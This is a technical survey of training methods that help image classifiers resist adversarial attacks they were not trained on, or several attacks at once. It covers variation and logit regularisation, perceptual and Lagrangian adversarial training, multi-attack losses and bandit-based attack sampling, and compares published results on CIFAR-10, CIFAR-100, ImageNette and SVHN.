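Adversarial training protects mainly against the attack it uses. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ2 attack, and it had 70.02% accuracy under that attack but only 0.79% under StAdv, a warping attack. A developer who can't list every future attack wants a loss term that narrows this gap using only the attack available during training.

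An unforeseen attack is one that appears in testing but not in training. The mildest kind is the training attack with a larger budget, and Liu and Ojha claim that their mutual-learning loss helps against such stronger attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines the term more strictly, requiring the new threat model to allow every perturbation the training one allows, and others besides. If it allowed only some of them, the worst-case training loss would already bound the loss under the new attack. The paper's experiments therefore count an image as robust only if both the training attack and the new one fail on it.

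### Two penalties on how far the outputs move

Variation regularisation, or VR, is the penalty that Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal propose. It measures the largest distance between the outputs for any two attacked versions of the same image:

$$R_{\mathrm{VR}}(x) = \max_{u,\,v \,\in\, C(x)} \|h(u) - h(v)\|_2$$

Here C(x) is the set of perturbed versions of the image x that the training attack allows, and h gives the network's outputs. Training adds λ times the batch average of R to the adversarial training loss. PGD estimates R by perturbing two copies of the image at once to push their outputs apart.

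Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, or ALR, measures the largest distance from the clean image's logits instead:

$$R_{\mathrm{ALR}}(x) = \max_{u \,\in\, C(x)} \|h(u) - h(x)\|_2$$

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues introduced ALR in 2025. It penalises logit distance, as adversarial logit pairing does, but it searches for the largest output shift, as TRADES does. Neither VR nor ALR needs the correct label.

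The two penalties are close relatives. Suppose a network has a single output, which equals 5 on the clean image. If the attack can move it anywhere between 4 and 8, ALR is 3 and VR is 4. If the attack can move it anywhere between 2 and 8, ALR is still 3 but VR is 6. By the triangle inequality, VR can never exceed twice ALR:

$$\|h(u) - h(v)\|_2 \le \|h(u) - h(x)\|_2 + \|h(x) - h(v)\|_2 \le 2\,R_{\mathrm{ALR}}(x)$$

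VR can't be smaller than ALR, because one of VR's two copies could be the clean image. This holds only if both penalties use outputs from the same layer, such as the logits. Since VR can be larger than ALR, equal coefficients don't give the two penalties equal strength.

### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Let L₁ and L₂ be a network's average losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the largest distances that the two attacks can move an image's logits from their clean values, averaged over a sample of n images. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues show that, with high probability,

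$$L_1 - L_2 \le M_1\,(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2) + D$$

M₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits change, and D is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The losses under the two attacks can differ by at most M₁ times the distance between the two sets of attacked logits, and that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean logits, again by the triangle inequality. The bound holds even if neither threat model contains the other.

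The sum includes the logit shifts under both the training attack and the new attack, and training doesn't directly reduce the shift under the new attack. For cross-entropy, M₁ is √2. Suppose the training attack moves the logits by 1 on average and the new attack moves them by 4. Ignoring D, the bound is √2 × 5, or about 7.1. A penalty that removed the shift under the training attack would lower the bound only to √2 × 4, or about 5.7. So the theorem gives a reason to try ALR but doesn't guarantee that its benefit transfers to new attacks.

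For robustness to transfer, reducing the variation under the training threat model must also reduce it under the new one. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal formalize this with an expansion function, an increasing function s such that the variation under the new threat model is at most s applied to the variation under the training one. This function is simple for a linear network attacked with a larger ℓ2 budget, because doubling the radius exactly doubles the variation. If training uses only clean images, no such function exists in general, since the variation over a single point is zero for every network, however it behaves elsewhere.

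For deep networks the evidence is empirical. The team measured variation on 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 and found that a straight line of modest slope bounded the variation under the new threat model in all four pairings tested. But every pairing used ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, so this is weak evidence about warping or recolouring, and the line may not hold for other networks. The team concedes that its bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under unforeseen attacks.

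A small gap between attacks is also not enough by itself. A network that gives the same output for every image has no logit shift and no gap between attacks, but it classifies only 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The adversarial training loss has to keep the network accurate while the penalty reduces the gap. The theorem also doesn't directly bound a difference in accuracy, because even a small change in the logits can change the predicted class.

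### Gains from variation regularisation

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained networks with and without VR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tested with the training attack, an ℓ∞ budget of 12/255, an ℓ2 budget of 1, StAdv and ReColorAdv. Each cell shows accuracy without VR and then with it:

| Dataset and network | Training attack | Clean | StAdv | Union of all attacks |
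|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 88.49% → 85.21% | 0.76% → 34.40% | 0.33% → 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 82.83% → 72.91% | 4.38% → 18.62% | 2.48% → 12.59% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 85.93% → 72.73% | 2.28% → 25.33% | 1.10% → 14.72% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 79.67% → 77.80% | 7.31% → 10.57% | 4.35% → 6.83% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 88.94% → 85.22% | 1.27% → 18.04% | 0.00% → 6.80% |
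| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 80.56% → 78.01% | 34.27% → 42.37% | 25.68% → 31.82% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 60.92% → 51.53% | 1.80% → 5.12% | 0.40% → 3.11% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 54.94% → 48.97% | 3.99% → 4.96% | 2.42% → 3.48% |

Union accuracy rises in every row, and accuracy under the training attack mostly holds steady or improves, but clean accuracy falls. WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, loses 13.2 points of clean accuracy and gains 13.6 points of union accuracy. If all errors are equally bad, that trade is worthwhile only when about half or more of all inputs face the worst of these attacks. For the ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2, the break-even share is about 22%. The coefficient varies between 0.1 and 1 across rows, so we can't tell from the table which network suits VR best.

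### ALR and random noise against twelve attacks

In 2025, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested a broader set of attacks on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10. They used ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColorAdv, plus eight attacks from ImageNet-UA, a collection that Kaufmann and colleagues built in 2019 for testing robustness to unforeseen attacks. Each of the eight searches for the most harmful form of a particular distortion, such as snow, wood grain or JPEG compression.

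The team also tried a cheaper penalty that measures how far the logits move under random noise and needs no search at all. These are the results for networks trained on the ℓ2 attack alone, with a coefficient of 0.5 for ALR and 5 for uniform noise:

| Test | No penalty | ALR | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.08% | 89.57% | 88.34% |
| ℓ2 (training attack) | 70.02% | 70.29% | 66.66% |
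| ℓ∞ | 29.38% | 34.16% | 27.41% |
| StAdv | 0.79% | 17.44% | 26.22% |
| ReColorAdv | 33.69% | 51.04% | 60.22% |
| Gabor | 66.93% | 65.63% | 69.16% |
| Snow | 24.59% | 28.71% | 26.67% |
| Pixel | 14.99% | 22.50% | 22.57% |
| JPEG | 64.22% | 66.76% | 64.08% |
| Elastic | 45.13% | 48.80% | 46.83% |
| Wood | 70.85% | 73.24% | 71.14% |
| Glitch | 80.30% | 79.66% | 77.60% |
| Kaleidoscope | 30.08% | 28.83% | 31.36% |
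| **Average of the twelve** | 44.25% | 48.92% | 49.16% |
| **Union of the twelve** | 0.10% | 5.94% | 6.23% |

ALR lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises average accuracy over the twelve attacks by 4.7 points. StAdv and ReColorAdv account for about three fifths of that gain. Over the other ten attacks, the average gain is 2.2 points, and accuracy falls slightly on three of them. Union accuracy rises from 0.10% to 5.94%, but an attacker who can choose among the twelve attacks still succeeds on about 94% of images.

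With ℓ∞ as the training attack, the pattern is similar:

| Penalty | Clean | ℓ∞ (training attack) | StAdv | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| VR | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
| ALR | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| Uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 51.63% | 8.36% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 52.06% | 6.28% |

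Plain noise may do surprisingly well because it is so large, even though a random perturbation seldom points in a harmful direction. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If that refers to the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as the attack budgets, its typical ℓ2 length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 11, or about 22 times the ℓ2 budget. The uniform noise runs from −2 to 2, which is wider than the whole range of pixel values. These penalties therefore discourage sensitivity to much larger changes than the training attack can make. Recolouring and warping also produce large pixel changes, and the noise penalties help most against those two attacks.

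Uniform noise lowers accuracy under the ℓ∞ training attack by 10.4 points, whereas ALR leaves it roughly unchanged. Adding more noise raised average and union accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack. So noise suits a developer who cares more about the whole range of possible attacks than about the known one, and who is training from scratch, because the result doesn't carry over to later fine-tuning on new attacks.

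### Why the size of the gain varies so much

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues report much larger gains in a separate test with a coefficient of 1 and only four attacks. The network and the ℓ2 training attack are the same as before:

| Test | No penalty | ALR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.17% | 89.43% |
| ℓ2 (training attack) | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| ℓ∞ | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| StAdv | 2.08% | 48.23% |
| ReColorAdv | 44.94% | 65.46% |
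| **Average of the four** | 36.28% | 54.38% |
| **Union of the four** | 1.24% | 31.27% |
| Training time | 8.68 hours | 17.17 hours |

It is unclear how much training time ALR adds. Another table in the same paper lists the same accuracies with training times of 8.35 hours without ALR and 11.15 hours with it, so ALR either added a third to the training time or nearly doubled it.

Much of the contrast with the twelve-attack test comes from the choice of attacks. StAdv and ReColorAdv, which ALR helps most, make up half of the set of four and a sixth of the set of twelve, so the same gains on them would raise the four-attack average three times as much. Union accuracy also cannot rise as attacks are added. In the twelve-attack test, the ALR network classified 22.50% of images correctly under the Pixel attack. If the network with the larger coefficient did about as well under that attack, adding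 it to the set of four would lower the network's union accuracy from 31.27% to about 22.5% or less.

The size of the ALR coefficient also matters. After ℓ2 training, StAdv accuracy was 0.79% with a coefficient of 0, 2.27% with 0.1, 4.29% with 0.2 and 17.44% with 0.5. Most of the gain came between 0.2 and 0.5, so a developer who stopped at 0.2 would have concluded that ALR barely works. Clean accuracy changed much less, from 91.08% to 90.40%, 89.49% and 89.57% over the same coefficients.

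But the coefficient can't explain every difference between the tests, because results differ even where the training method is the same. The unpenalised ℓ2 network scores 33.69% under ReColorAdv in one test and 44.94% in the other. The ℓ∞ network with ALR scores 19.50% under StAdv in one table and 34.78% in another, though its clean accuracy is 83.18% in both. Differences in the training runs or in how the attacks were run could produce such gaps. Comparing two networks within one table is therefore safer than comparing the jump to 48.23% with the jump to 17.44%.

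Some of the sweeps are also erratic. For networks trained on the Elastic attack, StAdv accuracy was 7.5% without ALR, then 51.4%, 17.6% and 40.1% as the coefficient rose through the same three values. The penalty's effect is unlikely to oscillate like this, so results probably vary a lot between runs. ALR did not improve transfer for networks trained on StAdv. Their average accuracy over the twelve attacks was 34.24% without ALR and 34.11% with a coefficient of 0.5.

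Gains on other datasets are smaller. Over the same four attacks, ALR raised union accuracy on ImageNette from 3.16% to 18.01% after ℓ2 training, but only from 50.32% to 52.92% after ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy rose from 2.34% to 4.37% after ℓ2 training and from 7.45% to 8.62% after ℓ∞ training, but clean accuracy fell by more than that in both cases, by 4.2 and 5.6 points respectively.

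Loss terms for text classifiers can also fail against attacks they were not trained on. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that a penalty which gives synonyms similar vectors targets word substitution but fails against attacks on characters or whole sentences. Penalties that align the outputs for clean and attacked text are limited against new attacks because they depend on the attacked examples used in training. Their strength is also hard to set. These remarks come from a review of earlier methods and don't provide a measurement of how much protection would carry over to new attacks.

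### Widening the training attack

A trainer can also keep the same loss and choose an attack that covers more kinds of change. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, replaces the pixel norm with LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception. LPIPS passes two images through a trained network, normalises the outputs of its convolutional layers, and takes the ℓ2 distance between them. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains on adversarial images within a set LPIPS distance of the original. These can include warped and recoloured images that lie far outside the usual pixel budgets. Unlike some earlier defences against unforeseen attacks, PAT doesn't refuse to classify certain inputs.

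Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal object that the LPIPS threat model contains much of the threat models used to test PAT, so by their definition those tests don't involve an unforeseen adversary. This overlap matters for interpreting PAT's results, but a developer who only wants a robust network might see it as the reason to use PAT.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that PAT owes its success less to LPIPS than to how it searches. PAT's practical attack doesn't enforce a hard limit but charges a price for distance. They keep the price and replace LPIPS with the plain ℓ2 norm:

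$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

The penalty λ‖δ‖₂ is used only in the attacker's search. Training then minimises the ordinary loss on the resulting image. The search resembles PGD without the projection and takes five steps, each along a gradient scaled so that its largest component is 1. Over these steps, the coefficient of ‖δ‖₂ rises from 0.1λ to about 0.63λ, and the step size shrinks to about a sixth of its first value.

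The early steps move far from the original image to find a high loss, and the later ones shrink the perturbation. An attack with a fixed penalty on distance makes larger changes to images where extra distance raises the loss more. In practice, it changes images that the network confidently classifies correctly by a large amount and images that it confidently gets wrong hardly at all.

The theoretical argument resembles an expansion function. At the attacker's optimum, λ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the ℓ2 budget. If another attack makes perturbations of slightly different length, the loss can therefore grow by only about λ times the difference. This approximation holds for small differences, but a permitted recolouring of a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of about 5. Azizmalayeri and Rohban also measured this rate in trained networks and found the lowest value,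 0.38, in their own. Among the other networks, the rate is a poor predictor of robustness to unforeseen attacks. Standard ℓ∞ training has a lower rate than PAT (0.63 against 0.76) but does much worse against these attacks.

To compare methods fairly, they adjusted each one's training budget until most networks had a clean accuracy near 80% on CIFAR-10. These are some of the results for ResNet-18:

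| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average of seven unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 79.98% | 53.41% | 16.17% | 58.94% | 40.84% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 78.59% | 45.60% | 19.73% | 53.57% | 47.72% |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | 79.54% | 51.91% | 24.22% | 60.57% | 44.79% |
| MART, ℓ∞ | 80.01% | 54.03% | 18.45% | 59.61% | 43.00% |
| PAT | 80.31% | 43.19% | 45.31% | 66.45% | 49.44% |
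| Lagrangian | 80.43% | 48.12% | 41.57% | 69.14% | 55.37% |

The Lagrangian method leads PAT by 5.9 points on average, although PAT does better against warping. Two of the seven attacks, random noise and a fixed blur, don't search for a weakness. Without them the lead is 4.2 points. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the lead is 3.2 points. The Lagrangian attack also needs less computation, since it takes five steps to PAT's ten, and each PAT step needs about 1.2 times as much computation as a Lagrangian step.

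MART has the highest ℓ∞ accuracy in the table but one of the lowest averages over unforeseen attacks. It gives extra weight to misclassified images, while the Lagrangian attack hardly perturbs them. To test the effect of this difference, Azizmalayeri and Rohban trained with PGD but shrank the perturbation budget on images where the network gave the correct class a low probability. With ℓ∞ training, the average over unforeseen attacks rose from 40.84% to 44.52%, while accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 53.41% to 51.45%. With ℓ2 training, the average rose by less than one percentage point. Emphasizing difficult images seems to fit a network more closely to the training attack, though this explains only part of the Lagrangian method's lead.

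Their "union mean" is an average over attacks, not union accuracy. It is 49.14% for the Lagrangian network, but that network classifies only 1.50% of images correctly under LPA, a strong attack that uses LPIPS, so its union accuracy can't be higher than that. PAT's accuracy under LPA is 5.14%, even though it trains with a faster version of the same attack.

A wider attack and a penalty can also work together. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal added VR to PAT on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 and two LPIPS budgets. The union covers ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColorAdv:

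| LPIPS budget in training | VR coefficient | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9% | 34.9% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

Without VR, doubling the budget raises union accuracy from 2.1% to 27.8% and lowers clean accuracy by 15 points. Adding VR at the smaller budget raises union accuracy to 24.9% and lowers clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, but it also lowers accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 7.4 points. As with ALR, almost all of the gain appears between two neighbouring coefficients. At the larger budget, VR adds one point to union accuracy but triples accuracy under LPA.

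## Training against several known attacks, together or one after another

A defender who can list the likely attacks can train against all of them rather than rely on robustness to one carrying over to the others. The defender must then decide how to combine the attacks in the loss. If the attacks become known at different times, the defender must also choose between updating the existing network and training a new one.

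### Averaging the losses or taking the worst

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, propose two losses. Both start by running all K attacks on every training input. If Aₖ(x) is the perturbed input that attack k produces, the losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{AVG}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, A_k(x), y) \qquad L_{\mathrm{MAX}} = \max_{k}\, L(\theta, A_k(x), y)$$

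Take a batch of two images and two attacks, with these losses:

| Image | ℓ∞ attack | Warping attack | AVG | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| **Batch mean** | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

AVG gives each of the four attacked images a quarter of the weight. MAX trains only on the warped version of image A and the ℓ∞ version of image B. The batch loss under MAX is higher than under either attack alone because a different attack is worst for each image.

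Suppose a weight update changes A's losses to 0.1 and 2.4, and B's to 0.5 and 0.8. The AVG loss falls from 1.05 to 0.95, but the MAX loss rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Minimizing AVG can therefore improve the model against an easy attack while making it worse against a hard one. MAX matches union accuracy better, since both measure the model against the worst attack for each input.

MAX compares the losses of the perturbations that each attack finds, so it rarely picks an attack that searches poorly, however harmful that attack's best perturbation would be. Both losses are also vulnerable to gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST digits with gradient-based ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and it seemed to resist all three. Attacks that don't use gradients then cut its accuracy to 52%.

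The other drawback is that training takes more computation. Creating the training images with four ten-step attacks requires 40 gradient computations per batch, compared with 10 for a single ten-step attack.

### One search across several norms

Multi steepest descent (MSD) reduces this cost by merging the searches. Maini, Wong and Kolter introduced it in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). Where MAX runs a full search for each norm and compares the results at the end, MSD compares after every step:

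$$\delta_p = \mathrm{Proj}_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y)$$

Here vₚ is the steepest step under norm p, and Projₚ brings the result back within that norm's budget. As with the linear classifier, the ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step moves only the pixel with the largest gradient. MSD computes all three steps, keeps the one that gives the highest loss, and continues from there.

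At each step, MSD computes one gradient and uses it for all the candidates. For three norms and ten steps, it needs ten gradient computations and 30 forward passes to compare candidates, while MAX needs 30 gradient computations. But the search is greedy, so the best step now can lead to a worse perturbation later. MSD also relies on every attack searching over pixel values. StAdv searches over displacements and ReColorAdv over colour functions, so neither fits directly into the MSD step.

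Changing one pixel value at a time makes an ℓ1 attack slow, so Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, changes every pixel value whose gradient is above a chosen percentile. At the 99th percentile, that is about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Published results for these methods are hard to compare. To compare MSD with Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks, Maini and colleagues had to retrain with only ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, at budgets of 4/255 and 2000/255. They also note that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so those networks' robust accuracies could be lower than reported.

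### Why robustness to one attack can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data, no classifier can resist two attacks at once. Their dataset has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with a fixed probability, say 95%. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η shrinks as 1/√d. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

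The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by 2η, or 0.04. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. Two simple classifiers have these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The ℓ1 attacker uses its whole budget to move the strong feature from +1 to −1. The ℓ∞ attacker can't move that feature as far, but it can make small changes to 10,000 weak features that shift their sum by 400, twice the sum's average size of 200.

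A cleverer combination of the features doesn't help. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower every weak feature of a class +1 input by 0.04. The strong feature still points to +1 with probability 95%, but the weak features now have the same distribution as in class −1. The ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a class −1 input, so that it also points to +1 with probability 95%, while the weak features keep their class −1 distribution. The two attacked inputs then follow the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to at least 100%. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

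A similar conflict exists between ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. If the features lie on a grid, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring every position the strong feature might move to, but then it relies on weak features that ℓ∞ noise can override. The lower bound on the average error approaches 50% as the number of possible positions grows, and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction already give 49 positions.

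Experiments suggest that the conflict is usually moderate on real images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained with MAX usually made 5–10% more errors under each attack than networks trained for that attack alone. Their proof shows how a conflict can arise, but they caution that the dataset it uses is much simpler than real data.

Training on several attacks also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a mixture of them, such as one that uses half of each attack's budget. Against a linear classifier, a mixture of two norm-bounded attacks does no more damage than the stronger attack alone. With weights (3, −4), the ℓ∞ attack in the earlier example lowered the margin by 0.7 and the ℓ1 attack by 0.4, so half of each lowers it by 0.55. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern in their CIFAR-10 networks. But mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations can do more damage than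 either attack alone, even against a linear classifier.

### Sampling one attack per batch

Drawing one attack at random for each batch is the least compute-intensive way to train against several attacks. If every attack is equally likely, the expected loss is the AVG loss, but the compute per batch does not grow with the number of attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested this with four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that random sampling came within half a percentage point of AVG in both average and union accuracy, with about a quarter of the training time.

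Croce and Hein's method, published in 2022 and known as E-AT, draws attacks in proportion to the network's current error:

$$p_k = \frac{e_k}{\sum_j e_j}$$

where eₖ is a running average of the error under attack k. If the averages for four attacks are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the probabilities are 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Croce and Hein designed the method for norm-bounded attacks and sampled only ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because robustness to those two gives robustness to the norms in between. Dai and colleagues extended it to arbitrary attacks.

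A high error can mean that the model has had too little training on an attack, or that the attack is hard to resist. Error-based sampling does not distinguish between these cases, so it can keep using batches on an attack even when they barely reduce the error. It also does not account for how training on one attack affects robustness to the others.

### Choosing attacks with a bandit algorithm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, try to account for these side effects. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns that machine's payoff only by playing it. Each attack corresponds to a machine, and its payoff has two parts.

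The first part is how quickly the loss under the attack has been falling. CAS fits a line to the logarithm of the loss over the attack's most recent uses and takes the negative of the slope. The second part is the attack's effect on the loss under other attacks. Suppose the ℓ∞ loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0 between two uses of the ℓ∞ attack, and training used snow three times and blur once in between. CAS divides the improvement, ln(1.2/1.0) ≈ 0.182, in proportion to use, so snow gets 0.137 and blur gets 0.046. This is a crude estimate of each attack's contribution, since blur might have produced the whole improvement while snow raised the loss.

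The sum of the two parts is the reward Rᵥ, and the score for attack v is

$$\tilde{R}_v = \exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N_v}}$$

where N is the total number of batches so far and Nᵥ is the number that used attack v. The square root favours attacks that training has rarely tried. After 200 batches, it is 1.03 for an attack used ten times and 0.46 for one used fifty times. CAS draws the next attack with probability proportional to its score times a weight that the defender sets.

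Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks that were already robust to one norm-bounded attack. They used 21 attacks: three norm-bounded ones, one based on perceptual distance, and 17 distortions such as fog and JPEG compression. The averages below weight the attacks by importance. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each norm-bounded attack counts six times as much as any other. For SVHN, which consists of house-number photographs, the extra weight goes to snow, blur and fog.

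| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 attacked | SVHN attacked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.90% | 33.51% | 16.61% | 40.20% | – |
| Random sampling | 84.62% | 51.41% | 27.53% | 55.91% | 2,387 s |
| Error-based sampling | 83.56% | 51.50% | 27.62% | 56.32% | 2,391 s |
| AVG | 84.56% | 51.46% | 27.43% | 56.33% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad | 84.44% | 52.07% | 28.14% | 57.58% | 47,824 s |
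| CAS | 85.26% | 51.79% | 27.99% | 57.76% | 2,408 s |

PCGrad computes a gradient for each attack and removes the parts that conflict. CAS comes close to or slightly beats PCGrad in about a twentieth of the time. But nearly all of the improvement comes from simply fine-tuning on a mixture of attacks, which adds about 18 points on CIFAR-10. CAS leads random sampling there by 0.4 points, roughly one standard deviation across five runs. Its 1.9-point lead on SVHN is more convincing.

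That lead seems to come from the side-effect reward. Without it, CAS scores 51.42% on CIFAR-10, 27.54% on CIFAR-100 and 55.77% on SVHN, almost the same as random sampling. These figures are all averages, so we can't tell from them whether CAS improves union accuracy.

Wang, Wei and colleagues also compared CAS with earlier defences on MultiRobustBench, a public benchmark that tests CIFAR-10 networks against many attacks at several strengths. Its average competitiveness ratio measures accuracy under each attack relative to the best available defence against it. The compute figures are in petaflops:

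| Network | Earlier method | Its ratio | CAS ratio | Its compute | CAS compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularisation | 58.74 | 61.87 | 39.0 | 28.3 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | Error-based sampling | 52.17 | 51.89 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| WRN-28-10 | MNG-AC | 63.54 | 61.05 | 621.0 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | PAT | 58.49 | 57.17 | 457.0 | 94.8 |

CAS has the higher ratio on only one of the four networks, but it needs less compute. On WRN-28-10, it uses a twelfth as much and loses 2.5 points. Wang, Wei and colleagues don't specify whether this compute figure includes training the robust network that CAS starts from. If it doesn't, the actual saving is smaller.

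### Attacks that arrive later

A defender often learns of a new attack after deploying the network. Continual robust training, as Dai and colleagues call it, starts with ordinary adversarial training on the known attack, then briefly fine-tunes the network whenever a new one appears. In their experiments, the first stage takes 100 epochs and each update takes ten, at a hundredth of the initial learning rate.

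The danger is forgetting. Wang, Wei and colleagues give an approximate limit on how far an update can safely move the weights. Let g be the gradient of the average loss over the old and new attacks, ψ the angle between g and the gradient for the new attack alone, and λ the largest curvature of the average loss. Moving the weights a distance r to reduce the new attack's loss changes the average loss by at most about

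$$-\|g\|\,r\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$$

This is negative when r is below 2‖g‖cos ψ/λ. If ‖g‖ is 1 and λ is 10, the limit is 0.16 when cos ψ is 0.8 and 0.02 when cos ψ is 0.1. The more the two attacks conflict, the less the model can safely be fine-tuned on the new one.

Dai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks, in that order. They also tried adding ALR, the penalty on the largest logit shift, in both the first stage and the updates. These are the results when each update uses only the newest attack, without ALR and then with it:

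| Latest attack in training | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.70% → 69.84% | 2.08% → 48.23% | 28.41% → 34.00% | 44.94% → 65.46% | 1.24% → 31.27% |
| StAdv | 45.45% → 62.22% | 54.50% → 61.50% | 6.09% → 21.40% | 41.98% → 70.87% | 5.87% → 21.14% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.53% → 69.15% | 11.17% → 47.33% | 41.63% → 42.08% | 63.46% → 68.62% | 7.74% → 36.62% |
| Recolouring | 66.47% → 61.58% | 3.93% → 25.77% | 29.60% → 27.43% | 69.03% → 69.26% | 2.49% → 19.20% |

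Fine-tuning on StAdv cuts ℓ2 accuracy from 69.70% to 45.45% without ALR, but only from 69.84% to 62.22% with it. Part of the difference arises because the network with ALR already had 48.23% accuracy under StAdv before fine-tuning, so it needed to change less. ALR slows forgetting but doesn't prevent it. After the recolouring update, StAdv accuracy with ALR drops from 47.33% to 25.77%, and union accuracy nearly halves.

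The better remedy is to keep training on the old attacks during each update, since the defender still knows how to run them. With error-based sampling and no ALR, accuracy against StAdv after the last update is 44.81%, compared with 3.93% when training uses only the newest attack. Adding ALR raises it to 58.50%.

### Updating a network or starting again

Once all four attacks are known, the defender can instead train a new network on them from scratch. For the updated networks, the hours below include the first stage and all three updates:

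| Training method | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, MAX | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.09 |
| From scratch, AVG | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.55 |
| From scratch, random sampling | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.15 |
| Updates with MAX | 83.64% | 57.71% | 36.02% | 26.75 |
| Updates with error-based sampling | 86.64% | 54.41% | 29.44% | 15.69 |
| Updates with error-based sampling and ALR | 87.62% | 58.85% | 34.92% | 26.86 |

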